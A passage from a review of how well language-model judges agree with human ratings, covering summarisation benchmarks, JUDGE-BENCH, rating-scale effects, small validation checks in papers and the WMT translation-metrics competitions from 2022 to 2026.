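Gao and colleagues also complain that some studies don't say how they grouped the scores. Rao and Callison-Burch found similar gaps when they reviewed 24 papers on LLM judges and related evaluators. Eleven of the papers mainly concern graded scores and usually report correlations, often several side by side. Seven concern pairwise preferences and mostly report agreement or win rates. Three concern yes-or-no verdicts, and the rest use panels of judges or a mixture of formats. The choice of statistic mostly suits the type of verdict. The bigger problem is that some papers drop ties, refusals and invalid answers while others count them as one of the valid categories, almost always without explanation.

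Their warning about redundant statistics has less support, since their list of the 24 papers contains no clear case of a paper reporting several equivalent coefficients on raw yes-or-no verdicts. The advice on ties is easier to justify. In their 100-item example, counting the "cannot assess" verdicts as "not met" gives yet another κ, 0.39. Two papers could therefore report different figures for the same judge, and a reader would reasonably conclude that one paper's judge was better.

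## Studies on rated summaries, dialogues and other texts

The most common way to test a judge is to correlate its scores with existing human ratings, which costs little. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* that ChatGPT scored 100 summaries in about two minutes for about two dollars, while people took about ten hours.

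### SummEval and G-Eval

SummEval, a dataset from 2021, is a standard choice for such tests. It contains machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria: coherence (whether the sentences fit together logically), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (whether each sentence reads well) and relevance (whether the summary picks out the important content). Researchers usually use the average of the three experts' scores as the gold label.

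Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, designed a GPT-4 judge for this kind of data. Notes by Lex's *G-EVAL*, a page of reading notes on the paper, outlines the procedure. The model first turns the description of a criterion into a list of evaluation steps, then works through the steps and fills in a score on a form. The final score is an average of the possible scores s, weighted by the probability p(s) that the model assigns to each:

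score = Σ s × p(s)

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to a coherence score of 4 for each of two summaries, with the other 30% on 5 for the first summary and on 3 for the second. Weighting each score by its probability gives 4.3 and 3.7, whereas the model's plain answers would probably have tied. If the model's probabilities aren't available, researchers can estimate the weighted score by running the same prompt many times and averaging the answers.

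With GPT-4, G-Eval reached a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings of summaries, higher than any earlier method in the paper's comparison. Part of this improvement may come from G-Eval's scores having fewer ties, since breaking ties can change the correlation without judging the text any better.

Shen and colleagues compared older metrics with LLM judges on the 1,200 SummEval summaries produced by abstractive systems. In their main prompt, they asked the judge for a one-sentence reason and then a score. The table gives Spearman correlations with the expert ratings, pooled over all 1,200 summaries.

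| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

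BARTScore uses the language model BART to compute how probable a summary is, given the article. The version in the table was further trained on summaries from the same news sources, but not on human ratings. GPT-4 beat ROUGE by a wide margin, but it led this version of BARTScore by only 0.07 on average, mostly because of consistency and fluency, and was slightly behind on coherence. ChatGPT was behind this BARTScore on average. Whether LLM judges beat older metrics in 2023 therefore depended on which judge and which metric were compared.

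### Agreement that varies by system

A judge can rank the 12 systems by picking the better one in each of the 66 pairs. Averaged over the four criteria, ChatGPT agreed with the experts on 89% of the pairs, GPT-4 on 85% and ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, on 68%. GPT-4 did worse than ChatGPT here even though it had better correlations on single summaries.

Shen and colleagues then looked at the 11 pairs of systems adjacent in the human ranking. Agreement dropped to 64% for ChatGPT and 61% for GPT-4, and was also 64% for the fine-tuned BARTScore. They conclude that LLM judges struggle to separate systems of similar quality, which is probably true, but these pairs are a harsh test. The top two systems have average human scores of 4.57 and 4.55, and another three experts might well have put them in the opposite order.

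ChatGPT's correlation with the experts varied widely when computed separately for each system's 100 summaries. In ratings of consistency, it was 0.53 on summaries by GPT-2 and −0.09 on summaries by T5, a much better summariser.

The figure for T5 is low because the experts gave most of its summaries a perfect 5 for consistency, so the correlation depends mainly on how ChatGPT scored the few that were slightly flawed. T5's average consistency score from the experts was 4.93, which means its hundred summaries lost about 7 points in total. Each summary's score is an average of three whole numbers, so any summary below 5 loses at least a third of a point, and at most 21 or 22 summaries can have scored below 5.

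In the most extreme case, GPT-4 gave full marks for consistency to every summary by a system called Unified-ext-abs, which leaves its correlation with the experts' ratings undefined. The experts' average for the same summaries was 4.96, so GPT-4 was almost exactly right about their overall level, and the undefined correlation is little evidence that it judged them badly.

GPT-4's full marks for relevance are harder to justify. It gave the three best systems, T5, BART and Pegasus, averages between 4.95 and 4.97, while the experts gave them between 4.23 and 4.26. Because GPT-4 gave nearly all of these systems' summaries the top score, it could hardly distinguish the better ones.

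Shen and colleagues summarise the pattern with a "meta-correlation". For each system i, they take the average human score Q_i and the judge's correlation with human scores on that system's summaries, P_i. They then correlate the two lists:

M = correlation of (Q_1, …, Q_12) with (P_1, …, P_12)

A judge that works equally well on good and bad systems would have an M near zero. GPT-4's was −0.96 for relevance and −0.84 for fluency, so its agreement with the experts was lowest on the best systems. The fine-tuned BARTScore, which is not an LLM judge, had the same problem, with an M of −0.85 for relevance. ROUGE's correlations did not decline significantly, but they were already so low that they had little room to fall.

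### Mixing up the criteria

The scale's upper limit does not explain some of the errors. The experts gave GPT-2's summaries an average of 3.63 for coherence and those of Fast-abs-rl, another early system, 2.38. GPT-4 reversed the order, giving them 2.99 and 4.41 respectively.

One possible reason is that GPT-4 was partly scoring something other than coherence. GPT-2's summaries had the second-lowest consistency score of the twelve systems, and factual errors sometimes affected GPT-4's coherence scores. In one explanation that Shen and colleagues print, GPT-4 marked down a summary's coherence because the summary misidentified the person a football pundit had quarrelled with. In another, it gave a one-sentence summary 1 out of 5 for fluency because the summary left out too much information.

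They did not count how often GPT-4 made this mistake. In a preliminary check of ChatGPT's consistency scores, 42% of its explanations for the weakest system included reasons unrelated to consistency, compared with 10% for T5. SummEval's creators found that non-expert raters make the same mistake. Because of it, a judge's four scores are not independent, and a new system that scores higher on both coherence and relevance may have improved in only one respect.

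A second prompt made ChatGPT choose from five ready-made descriptions, one for each score, instead of inventing its own reasons. Its average scores moved closer to the experts' on every criterion except relevance, but its correlations with their scores improved only for coherence and fluency. Shen and colleagues suggest running both prompts and using human raters when the results disagree. For consistency, the two prompts tended to agree more on the systems where ChatGPT also agreed more with the experts. For relevance there was no such relationship, so disagreement between the prompts doesn't help identify where ChatGPT's scores are unreliable.

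### Twenty datasets instead of one

A judge that does well on news summaries may do badly on other texts. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 language models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. The items include summaries, dialogues, translations, recipes, reasoning steps and human-written sentences. Where possible, the researchers gave each model the human raters' instructions, plus a request to answer without explaining. When a model gave no valid answer, they substituted a random one.

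The table shows selected results. The first three rows give Cohen's kappa on categories, and the rest give Spearman correlations on graded scores. The last column shows how well one person's ratings typically agreed with the combined ratings of everyone who rated the item.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Mixtral-8x22B | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS (facts in summaries) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
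| Topical Chat (dialogue) | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 (safety of chatbot replies) | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.16 | 0.27 |
| Recipe generation | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| NewsRoom (summaries) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| DailyDialog (dialogue) | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Persona Chat (dialogue) | 0.22 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| SummEval | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.54 | – |

GPT-4o agreed with the combined human ratings about as well as a single rater did on QAGS and NewsRoom, and better than a single rater on recipes. On most of the other datasets with this comparison, its agreement was well below a single rater's. Results varied even among dialogue datasets, from close to human agreement on DailyDialog to almost no agreement on Topical Chat. Validating GPT-4o on DailyDialog would therefore have given a badly misleading picture of its performance on Topical Chat.

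The negative kappas on safety are more worrying than values near zero. Models often refused to judge sensitive material, but replacing those refusals with random answers would only pull kappa towards zero. A kappa of −0.24 must come from valid answers that disagree with people more often than chance would predict.

On graded scores, GPT-4o had the highest average correlation, at 0.50, compared with 0.44 for Mixtral-8x22B and 0.43 for Llama-3.1-70B, which are both open-weight models. On categories, GPT-4o and Llama tied at 0.28. The models differed more on instruction-following items designed to mislead a judge, where GPT-4o scored 0.58, Llama 0.46 and Mixtral 0.20. Still, the open-weight models were close enough in 2024 that GPT-4o was not the obvious choice for every task, and on SummEval it did worse than both.

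GPT-4o's correlation of 0.35 on SummEval is well below the 0.48 that Shen and colleagues found for GPT-4 and the 0.51 reported for G-Eval. The studies used different GPT-4 versions and prompts, and may have grouped the scores differently. A published correlation therefore applies to one model with one prompt, and may not hold if either changes. In JUDGE-BENCH, asking the models to reason first, showing them examples and rewording the prompts brought no systematic improvement.

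Bavaresco and colleagues found that all the models they compared on graded scores agreed better with non-experts than with experts. They tentatively suggest that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. But experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the tasks may explain the difference. On DICES-350, a set of safety judgements labelled by both groups, GPT-4o's kappa was about the same with experts (−0.20) as with crowd workers (−0.22).

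### Changing the rating scale

Model judges and people may also use rating scales differently. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, including SummEval and MT-Bench. All raters could use fractions, so the scales differed only in range.

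The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which resembles Pearson's r but also falls when one side's scores are uniformly higher. The ICC between the average student score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Of the six models, GPT-4o came closest to the students, with an ICC of 0.816 on the 0–5 scale, ahead of the newer Gemini-2.5-flash at 0.782.

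These figures pool six very different kinds of task, and results vary much more across the individual benchmarks. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC was 0.905 for judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, but 0.582 on SummEval and 0.517 on MT-Bench. On SummEval, it was 0.463 with the 0–10 scale and 0.567 with the 0–100 scale. MT-Bench had its best result on the 0–10 scale, which had the worst result overall.

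Each benchmark had only 25 items, so such differences may well be due to chance. An ordinary correlation of 0.58 on 25 items has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.79, and an ICC is about as uncertain. The study gives a reason to keep the scale fixed when comparing judges, but not much reason to expect 0–5 to be best for a new task.

The more robust finding is that the choice of scale changes which open-ended answers a judge scores highly, as well as the numbers it gives them. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and measured how well they agreed across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.96 for moral-choice questions and 0.74 on MT-Bench, which has open-ended questions.

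### Checks inside papers

Many researchers who use GPT-4 as a judge are studying something else and only need a score. Some justify using it by citing earlier validation studies. *Multimodal Cognitive Reframing Therapy via Multi-hop Psychotherapeutic Reasoning* (2025) cites the G-Eval paper, Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench study and others when it introduces GPT-4 as a judge of AI therapists. None of that evidence was about empathy in therapy, and JUDGE-BENCH shows how poorly results can carry over from one task to another. The researchers also hired two psychotherapists to evaluate the same kind of responses, which is a stronger safeguard than the citations.

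Other papers include their own check of the judge. This has a big advantage over the large benchmarks because it tests the judge on the paper's own task and prompt, but the samples are usually small.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLFLOW*, used GPT-4 both to write dialogues in which an assistant calls software tools and to score them from 1 to 5. Four computer science PhD students scored 50 of the dialogues on the same criteria. The Pearson correlations between their scores and GPT-4's were 0.61 for naturalness, 0.76 for coherence, 0.84 for helpfulness and 0.86 for accuracy. The paper concludes that GPT-4's evaluations are reliable.

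A confidence interval shows how much 50 items can establish. Correlations can't go above 1, so their sampling errors are lopsided. The usual remedy is Fisher's transformation, which puts r on a scale where the errors are nearly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.61, z is 0.709, and with n = 50 the standard error is 0.146. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.423 to 0.995. Converting these limits back gives an interval for the correlation of 0.40 to 0.76. For accuracy, the interval is 0.76 to 0.92.

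The evidence for GPT-4's accuracy scores is therefore fairly good. For naturalness, one of the two qualities the paper's method is meant to improve, the true correlation could be anywhere from mediocre to strong. The interval also reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of dialogues. Four other students, or raters who don't study computer science, might have given different scores.

In *Event-level Knowledge Editing*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score answers about the likely consequences of invented news events, and one of the authors scored 120 of the same answers. The Spearman correlation was 0.744, with a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.82, allowing for the slightly larger standard error of rank correlations. With only one human rater, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining disagreement is due to errors by GPT-4. As an author, the rater also knew the purpose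 of the study, which could have biased the scores.

Half of the 120 answers came from Mistral 7B and half from GPT-4. If one model's answers are clearly better, a judge can get part of its correlation just by telling the two models apart. GPT-4 also gave a higher average score than the author, 4.34 against 4.15. Correlation ignores that difference, but the paper's main results are the percentages of answers that got a 5, which a generous judge will inflate. Peng and colleagues also offer a multiple-choice version of the same questions, which needs no judge.

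Percentages of correct verdicts need similar care. In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with SpyRL, a method based on a find-the-spy game, and compared its creative writing with that of three rivals. Ten PhD students ranked the models' answers to 400 prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with GPT-4o's choices. On overall quality, people agreed with 91.0% of GPT-4o's verdicts in favour of SpyRL (precision), and GPT-4o favoured SpyRL in 93.8% of the cases where people did (recall).

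These figures look better than they are because SpyRL usually won. People preferred it in 72% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the rival and the prompt set, or 78% on average. A judge that chose SpyRL every time would have had a recall of 100% and a precision of 78%. Taking the average, GPT-4o's figures imply the following verdicts per 100 comparisons:

| | GPT-4o: SpyRL wins | GPT-4o: SpyRL doesn't win |
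|---|---|---|
| People: SpyRL wins | 73 | 5 |
| People: SpyRL doesn't win | 7 | 15 |

When people did not prefer SpyRL, GPT-4o agreed with them only about two-thirds of the time. Cohen's kappa is about 0.63, which is respectable but less impressive than "91%" sounds. This level of agreement may still be enough for comparing training methods. GPT-4o's overall win rates for SpyRL were within two percentage points of the human ones on one of the two prompt sets and one to ten points lower on the other, so GPT-4o did not exaggerate SpyRL's advantage in this study.

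Readers also may not see the checks that went badly. If a judge disagrees with the human raters, researchers can rewrite the prompt, switch to another model or leave the judge out of the paper. Published correlations are therefore likely to be somewhat higher than those a new user of the same judge should expect.

### Narrow quality ranges, old systems and leaked ratings

A correlation depends on how much the texts differ in quality as well as on how good the judge is. Suppose the human scores are exactly right and the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error. If the standard deviation of quality is σ_q and that of the error is σ_e, then:

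r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

With σ_q = 1 and σ_e = 0.75, the correlation is 0.80. If the texts differ half as much in quality and the judge makes the same errors, the correlation falls to 0.55. A similar pattern appears in the rating-scale study. On the 0–5 scale, the average model score differed from the average student score by about 10% of the scale on both SummEval and sentence similarity, but the ICC was 0.58 for SummEval and 0.91 for sentence similarity.

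A correlation measured on older systems is hard to apply to newer ones. The SummEval summaries come from systems built in 2019 or earlier, and they range from barely readable to very good. Current models rarely write barely readable ones, so a judge now has to distinguish between good texts, where Shen and colleagues found the weakest agreement. The JUDGE-BENCH results may show the same effect in translation. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.63 on English–German translations from 2020 and 0.22 on those from 2023, and the correlation also fell for every other model in the main comparison. Better translation systems would explain the drop, but the texts changed as well.

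Researchers also can't use old data to learn how a judge scores text by modern language models. Liu and colleagues warned in the G-Eval paper that LLM judges may favour text written by language models. A judge's scores could show that bias and still correlate well with human scores on SummEval, where the system most similar to a modern language model is GPT-2.

SummEval had been public for about two years when GPT-4 came out, so a model may have seen its texts and ratings in training. A correlation alone can't show whether the model judged the texts or remembered their ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues list such leakage among the risks of using existing datasets. They also point out that a judge can agree with people because both have the same biases, which would raise the correlation even without leakage. Collecting new ratings reduces the risk of leakage but doesn't address shared biases.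 Li and colleagues collected new ratings for old texts, and the small checks inside papers use new texts as well as new ratings, so their results are much less likely to reflect memorised scores.

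## Translation competitions

The metrics task in WMT's annual competition avoids most of the problems of testing a judge on old datasets. Professional annotators rate output from that year's translation systems, and every metric scores the same texts. Entrants must submit their scores before the ratings exist, so they cannot memorise the ratings or revise a prompt until its scores match them. WMT (2026) released its test set on 23 July and closed submissions on 2 August, but did not expect the human judgements until around September.

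### GEMBA and the trained metrics, 2022 to 2024

GEMBA with GPT-4 was better at ranking translation systems than every metric from the 2022 competition, but it was not an entry. Kocmi and Federmann ran it in 2023 on the competition's translations from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English. The human scores were already public when they compared prompts and models, an advantage the original entrants didn't have.

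Trained metrics soon regained the lead. In 2023, xCOMET, which marks errors as well as predicting a score, and MetricX ranked highest, with a GPT-4 version of GEMBA close behind. Freitag and colleagues found that trained metrics did well again in 2024, even on translations by language models. But these metrics had been trained on ratings from earlier competitions, and the test data had not changed much. Segments up to 2024 were single sentences, according to WMT, and the metrics task covered only a few language pairs.

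### The 2025 competition

The 2025 test covered much less familiar material. Lavie and colleagues expanded it from three language pairs to 16, including English into Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic. They used an automatic difficulty estimator to pick hard passages from news, short stories, social media and video transcripts. The segments were now as long as paragraphs, and each language pair had output from about 20 translation systems. For 14 of the pairs, professional translators wrote reference translations from scratch.

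The table shows selected results, averaged over those 14 pairs. The system-level figures are soft pairwise accuracy and the segment-level figures are tie-calibrated accuracy.

| Metric | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI o3) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini) | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
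| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25, reference version | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel, translation only | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel, source only | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest score at the system level, where it shared first rank with TASER-Ref, a judge built on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. At the segment level it ranked 18th. YiSi-1, which compares embeddings much as BERTScore does, ranked first at that level, followed by chrF and BERTScore. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than chrF for choosing between translation systems, but its average score across the two levels was slightly lower, at 0.669 compared with 0.672.

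The segment-level comparison isn't quite fair, because chrF and YiSi-1 used the reference translation and GPT-4.1 didn't. With o3 as the judge, TASER scored 0.549 at the segment level with a reference and 0.499 without one. The same gain would lift GPT-4.1 to about 0.54, still slightly behind chrF.

The prompt and method also seem to matter. GEMBA-v2 uses the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but scored 0.533 on segments, well above GPT-4.1 with the organisers' simple template. However, it did worse than GPT-4.1 at ranking systems.

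Metrics such as chrF can't be used on the two language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai. On these pairs, GEMBA-v2 had the best system-level score at 0.764, followed by GPT-4.1 at 0.725 and the trained metric MetricX-25 at 0.583. At the segment level, MetricX-25 (0.514) and GEMBA-v2 (0.512) were almost level, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.496. The case for an LLM judge over a trained metric is therefore strongest for ranking systems without references.

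### Sentinel metrics and the effect of ties

The two sentinel metrics, one computed without the translation and the other without the source, help readers interpret these scores. If a sentinel does well, other metrics may also be doing well for the wrong reasons.

The source-only sentinel gives every translation of the same source the same score. Its system-level result of 0.509 is about what a metric with no information should get when the human ranking is clear. At the segment level, every pair is a tie, so the sentinel gets credit only when the human scores are tied too. Its score of 0.193 therefore means that about 19% of the pairs were tied in the human ratings.

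A metric that assigned random, fine-grained scores would order half of the remaining 81% of pairs correctly, for an accuracy of about 0.40. Three LLM judges scored lower, with Claude 4 at 0.352, DeepSeek V3 at 0.368 and Command A at 0.382. All three ranked the systems well, so they are unlikely to be worse than chance at judging single translations.

This is probably because they gave many translations the same round number. If a human scores two translations 70 and 80 and a judge gives both 85, the judge gets no credit, whereas a random guess would be right half the time. Tie calibration can't break such ties, because it only turns small score differences into ties. Coarse scores hurt GPT-4 much less on the 2022 English–German data, where the human raters had tied 53% of pairs.

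The translation-only sentinel, which does not see the source, scored 0.494 at the segment level, slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.489. Lavie and colleagues write that the sentinels rank low throughout, as they should, but this one still outranked GPT-4.1. Dilanni and Deutsch had already found that tie-calibrated accuracy overrates this kind of sentinel. The 2025 segment-level ranking is therefore weak evidence that chrF judges single translations better than GPT-4.1 does.

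### Translation systems tuned on metrics

Neither ties nor the use of soft pairwise accuracy can explain why chrF also beat COMET-22 and MetricX at the system level. When Lavie and colleagues went back to plain pairwise accuracy, GPT-4.1 stayed at 0.849, and chrF and COMET-22 each fell by less than 0.01.

A better explanation is that some teams had tuned their translation systems on the metrics. A system might generate fifty candidate translations and submit the one COMET scores highest, or it might be trained with COMET's scores as a reward. Either method favours translations whose quality COMET overestimates, so COMET ranks the system too high. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which presented the organisers' automatic ranking, had warned of this problem. The organisers later replaced that ranking with one based on human ratings.

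To measure the effect, Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level comparison using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 |

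Removing the tuned systems shrank COMET-22's deficit against chrF from 0.080 to 0.016, so those systems seem to account for most of it. GPT-4.1 still led both. The translation-only sentinel gained even more than COMET-22, perhaps because it is built on the same language model and was trained on similar ratings, and so overrates the same kind of text. Removing systems also changes the mix of translations, which could account for some of the gains.

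LLM judges were largely unaffected in 2025, but that may change. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes using LLM judges to choose between a system's own translations. In one test, GPT-4o mini repeatedly revised a translation before a reranking step picked the best version. This gave better quality for the same budget than generating the candidates independently. If organisers score such a system with a similar judge, they are likely to overrate it, just as COMET overrated systems tuned on COMET.

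### Weak references

A poor reference can also mislead a metric. In 2025, the human raters scored the references alongside the machine translations, without assuming that the references were correct. The reference was alone in the top group in five language pairs, but it ranked much lower in three others. For English–Chinese, for example, it placed 11th to 13th of 19.

Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's system-level agreement on these two groups of languages. On the language pairs with weak references, agreement was lower by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF and 0.151 for BLEU, but by only 0.043 for COMET-22 and 0.030 for GPT-4.1. Weak references thus appear to reduce agreement most for metrics that rely on word or embedding matches.

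The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reference quality, though. Llama 3.1 8B, which was never given a reference, did better by 0.199 on the language pairs with weak references than on the others. The pairs with weak references have Russian, Chinese and German as target languages, while the other group includes Estonian and Icelandic, which a small language model probably handles less well. Differences between the languages may also explain some of the drop for chrF and YiSi-1.

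Weak references would make chrF look worse, so they can't explain why it did so well. The organisers suggest that the hard source texts, long segments, smaller number of segments and wide range of languages may have contributed, but they leave the question open. Their choice of inputs may also have helped chrF. To save effort, annotators rated only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This excluded the inputs on which chrF would have been least able to distinguish the systems.

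### Catastrophic translations

Some of the 2025 systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. Annotators often scored these translations below 10 out of 100, which Lavie and colleagues define as catastrophic.

To test detection, they gave each metric the score threshold that best separated catastrophic translations from the rest. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged translations that are catastrophic) with recall (the share of catastrophic translations that the metric flags). If ten translations are catastrophic and a metric flags ten, four of them correctly, its precision, recall and F1 are all 40%. The table also shows how well a second human annotator's scores identified the translations that the first had rated catastrophic.

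| Rater, F1 in % | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 | 13 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 | 15 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76 | 25 | 29 | 47 | 14 |
| Sentinel, source only | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 13 |

GPT-4.1 did far worse than the second human on Bhojpuri, and Claude 4 was much closer. On Arabic, GPT-4.1 scored 84%, but the source-only sentinel scored 76%, which was possible because catastrophic translations were so common. If 61% of translations are catastrophic, flagging every translation gives a precision of 61%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 76%. GPT-4.1's score was only about a third of the way from this baseline to the second human's.

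GPT-4.1 matched or beat the second human annotator on Icelandic and Russian, where the wrong language or script was not the main problem. But all the Russian scores are very low, and the two annotators hardly agreed on which Russian translations were catastrophic, so the Russian results are weak evidence about the judges.

GEMBA-v2 did poorly on Bhojpuri and Serbian even though it was among the better metrics at ranking systems. A judge can rank systems roughly correctly while missing a failure that would make a translation useless to its reader. This mattered in 2025 because the organisers used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would rate, and this filter did not flag the faulty ones. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) announced that automatic metrics would no longer be used to reduce the list of systems for human evaluation.

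### How large a difference has to be

Metric users also need to know how big a lead to take seriously. Lavie and colleagues estimated how the chance of a significant difference between two systems' human scores rises with the difference in their metric scores. They then found the smallest metric difference at which that chance reaches 80%.

For GPT-4.1 this is 6.1 points on its 100-point scale, compared with 3.0 points for BLEU and 2.8 for chrF. Much smaller differences have an 80% chance of being statistically significant in the metric's own scores, 1.5 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.87 for BLEU. If a new system scores 3 points higher with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the lead is probably not due to the choice of test passages, but human raters may well find no clear improvement. The thresholds are pooled over 14 language pairs, and the organisers warn against using them in place of a significance test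 or human evaluation.

### The 2026 competition

LLM judges led at both levels in 2026. The organisers presented their findings in October under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, reproduces some of the results, covering eight of the 21 language pairs. WMT had asked entrants to prioritise these eight if they couldn't score all 21.

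| Metric | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol beat chrF by a wide margin on segments, and neither used a reference. However, gemba-poly, a judge built on the older Llama 3.3 70B, did worse than chrF at both levels, so the results support the best recent judges but not LLM judges in general. Tencent's table doesn't include a GPT-4-class judge from OpenAI, so it can't show how GPT-4.1 would have done. It also doesn't settle how the best trained metrics compare, because COMET-22, xCOMET and COMETKiwi all date from 2023 or earlier.

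Both competitions used soft pairwise accuracy at the system level, so their results can be roughly compared. The best judge's lead over chrF fell from 0.060 in 2025 to 0.034 in 2026, but every score in the table was also closer to 1 than its 2025 counterpart. Measured by distance from a perfect score, the best judge disagreed with the human ranking 28% less than chrF did in 2025 and 31% less in 2026, so the system-level advantage looks fairly stable.

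The segment-level reversal is harder to explain because the judge models and the measure both changed between the two years. Newer judges tend to produce fewer ties. The organisers also replaced tie-calibrated accuracy with Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which takes the size of differences into account. PDP penalises a judge only slightly for tying two translations of nearly equal quality, so it may have removed some of the handicap that coarse scores caused in 2025.

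The human labels changed as well. Contrastive ESA shows annotators translations side by side and has them score in steps of 5 points, with a description for each range. Zouhar and colleagues tested the new instructions and interface without the side-by-side display, and the average difference between two annotators still fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Less noise in the labels lets every good metric reach a higher correlation with them. A small drawback of the side-by-side display is that a translation gets a slightly lower score when a stronger one is beside it.

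The references also changed, from professional translations written from scratch in 2025 to machine translations that people had edited or software had selected in 2026. An edited translation keeps much of the original system's wording, so chrF could favour systems with similar wording. Four of the eight priority language pairs were also new in 2026, including English into Indonesian and Northern Sámi. These changes happened at once, so the results don't show which caused the reversal.

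The 2025 scores and human ratings are public, so anyone could get a partial answer by recomputing that year's segment-level ranking with PDP. If GPT-4.1 then ranked above chrF, the measure would explain much of the change. Running GPT-4.1 on the 2026 data would also help separate the effect of newer models from other factors.

Entrants couldn't know how the new labels would affect their results. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an entry that uses GPT-5.4 without reasoning and asks only for a score, not a list of errors. They also entered a new task, identifying translations that need no correction, which required choosing a score above which a translation would count as error-free. The threshold that worked best on 2025 data might have been wrong for the new protocol, so they favoured prompts for which moving the threshold slightly made little difference.

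Their preparation for Northern Sámi shows how hard it is to check a judge on a language with few resources. They had no human ratings to test against, and neither of them speaks the language. They took 2,000 passages, treated half as correct and damaged the rest with omissions, extra words and punctuation errors. They acknowledge that a judge that detects such damage may still miss the errors a real translation system makes.

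Tencent also tested its own judge, TransRubric, on the 2026 data. The judge checks a translation against a list of possible problems before scoring it. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the underlying model, TransRubric scored 0.744 on segments and 0.920 on systems. Gemini with the organisers' prompt scored slightly lower on segments and slightly higher on systems. Tencent ran this test after the human ratings had become available, so it isn't equivalent to a competition entry.

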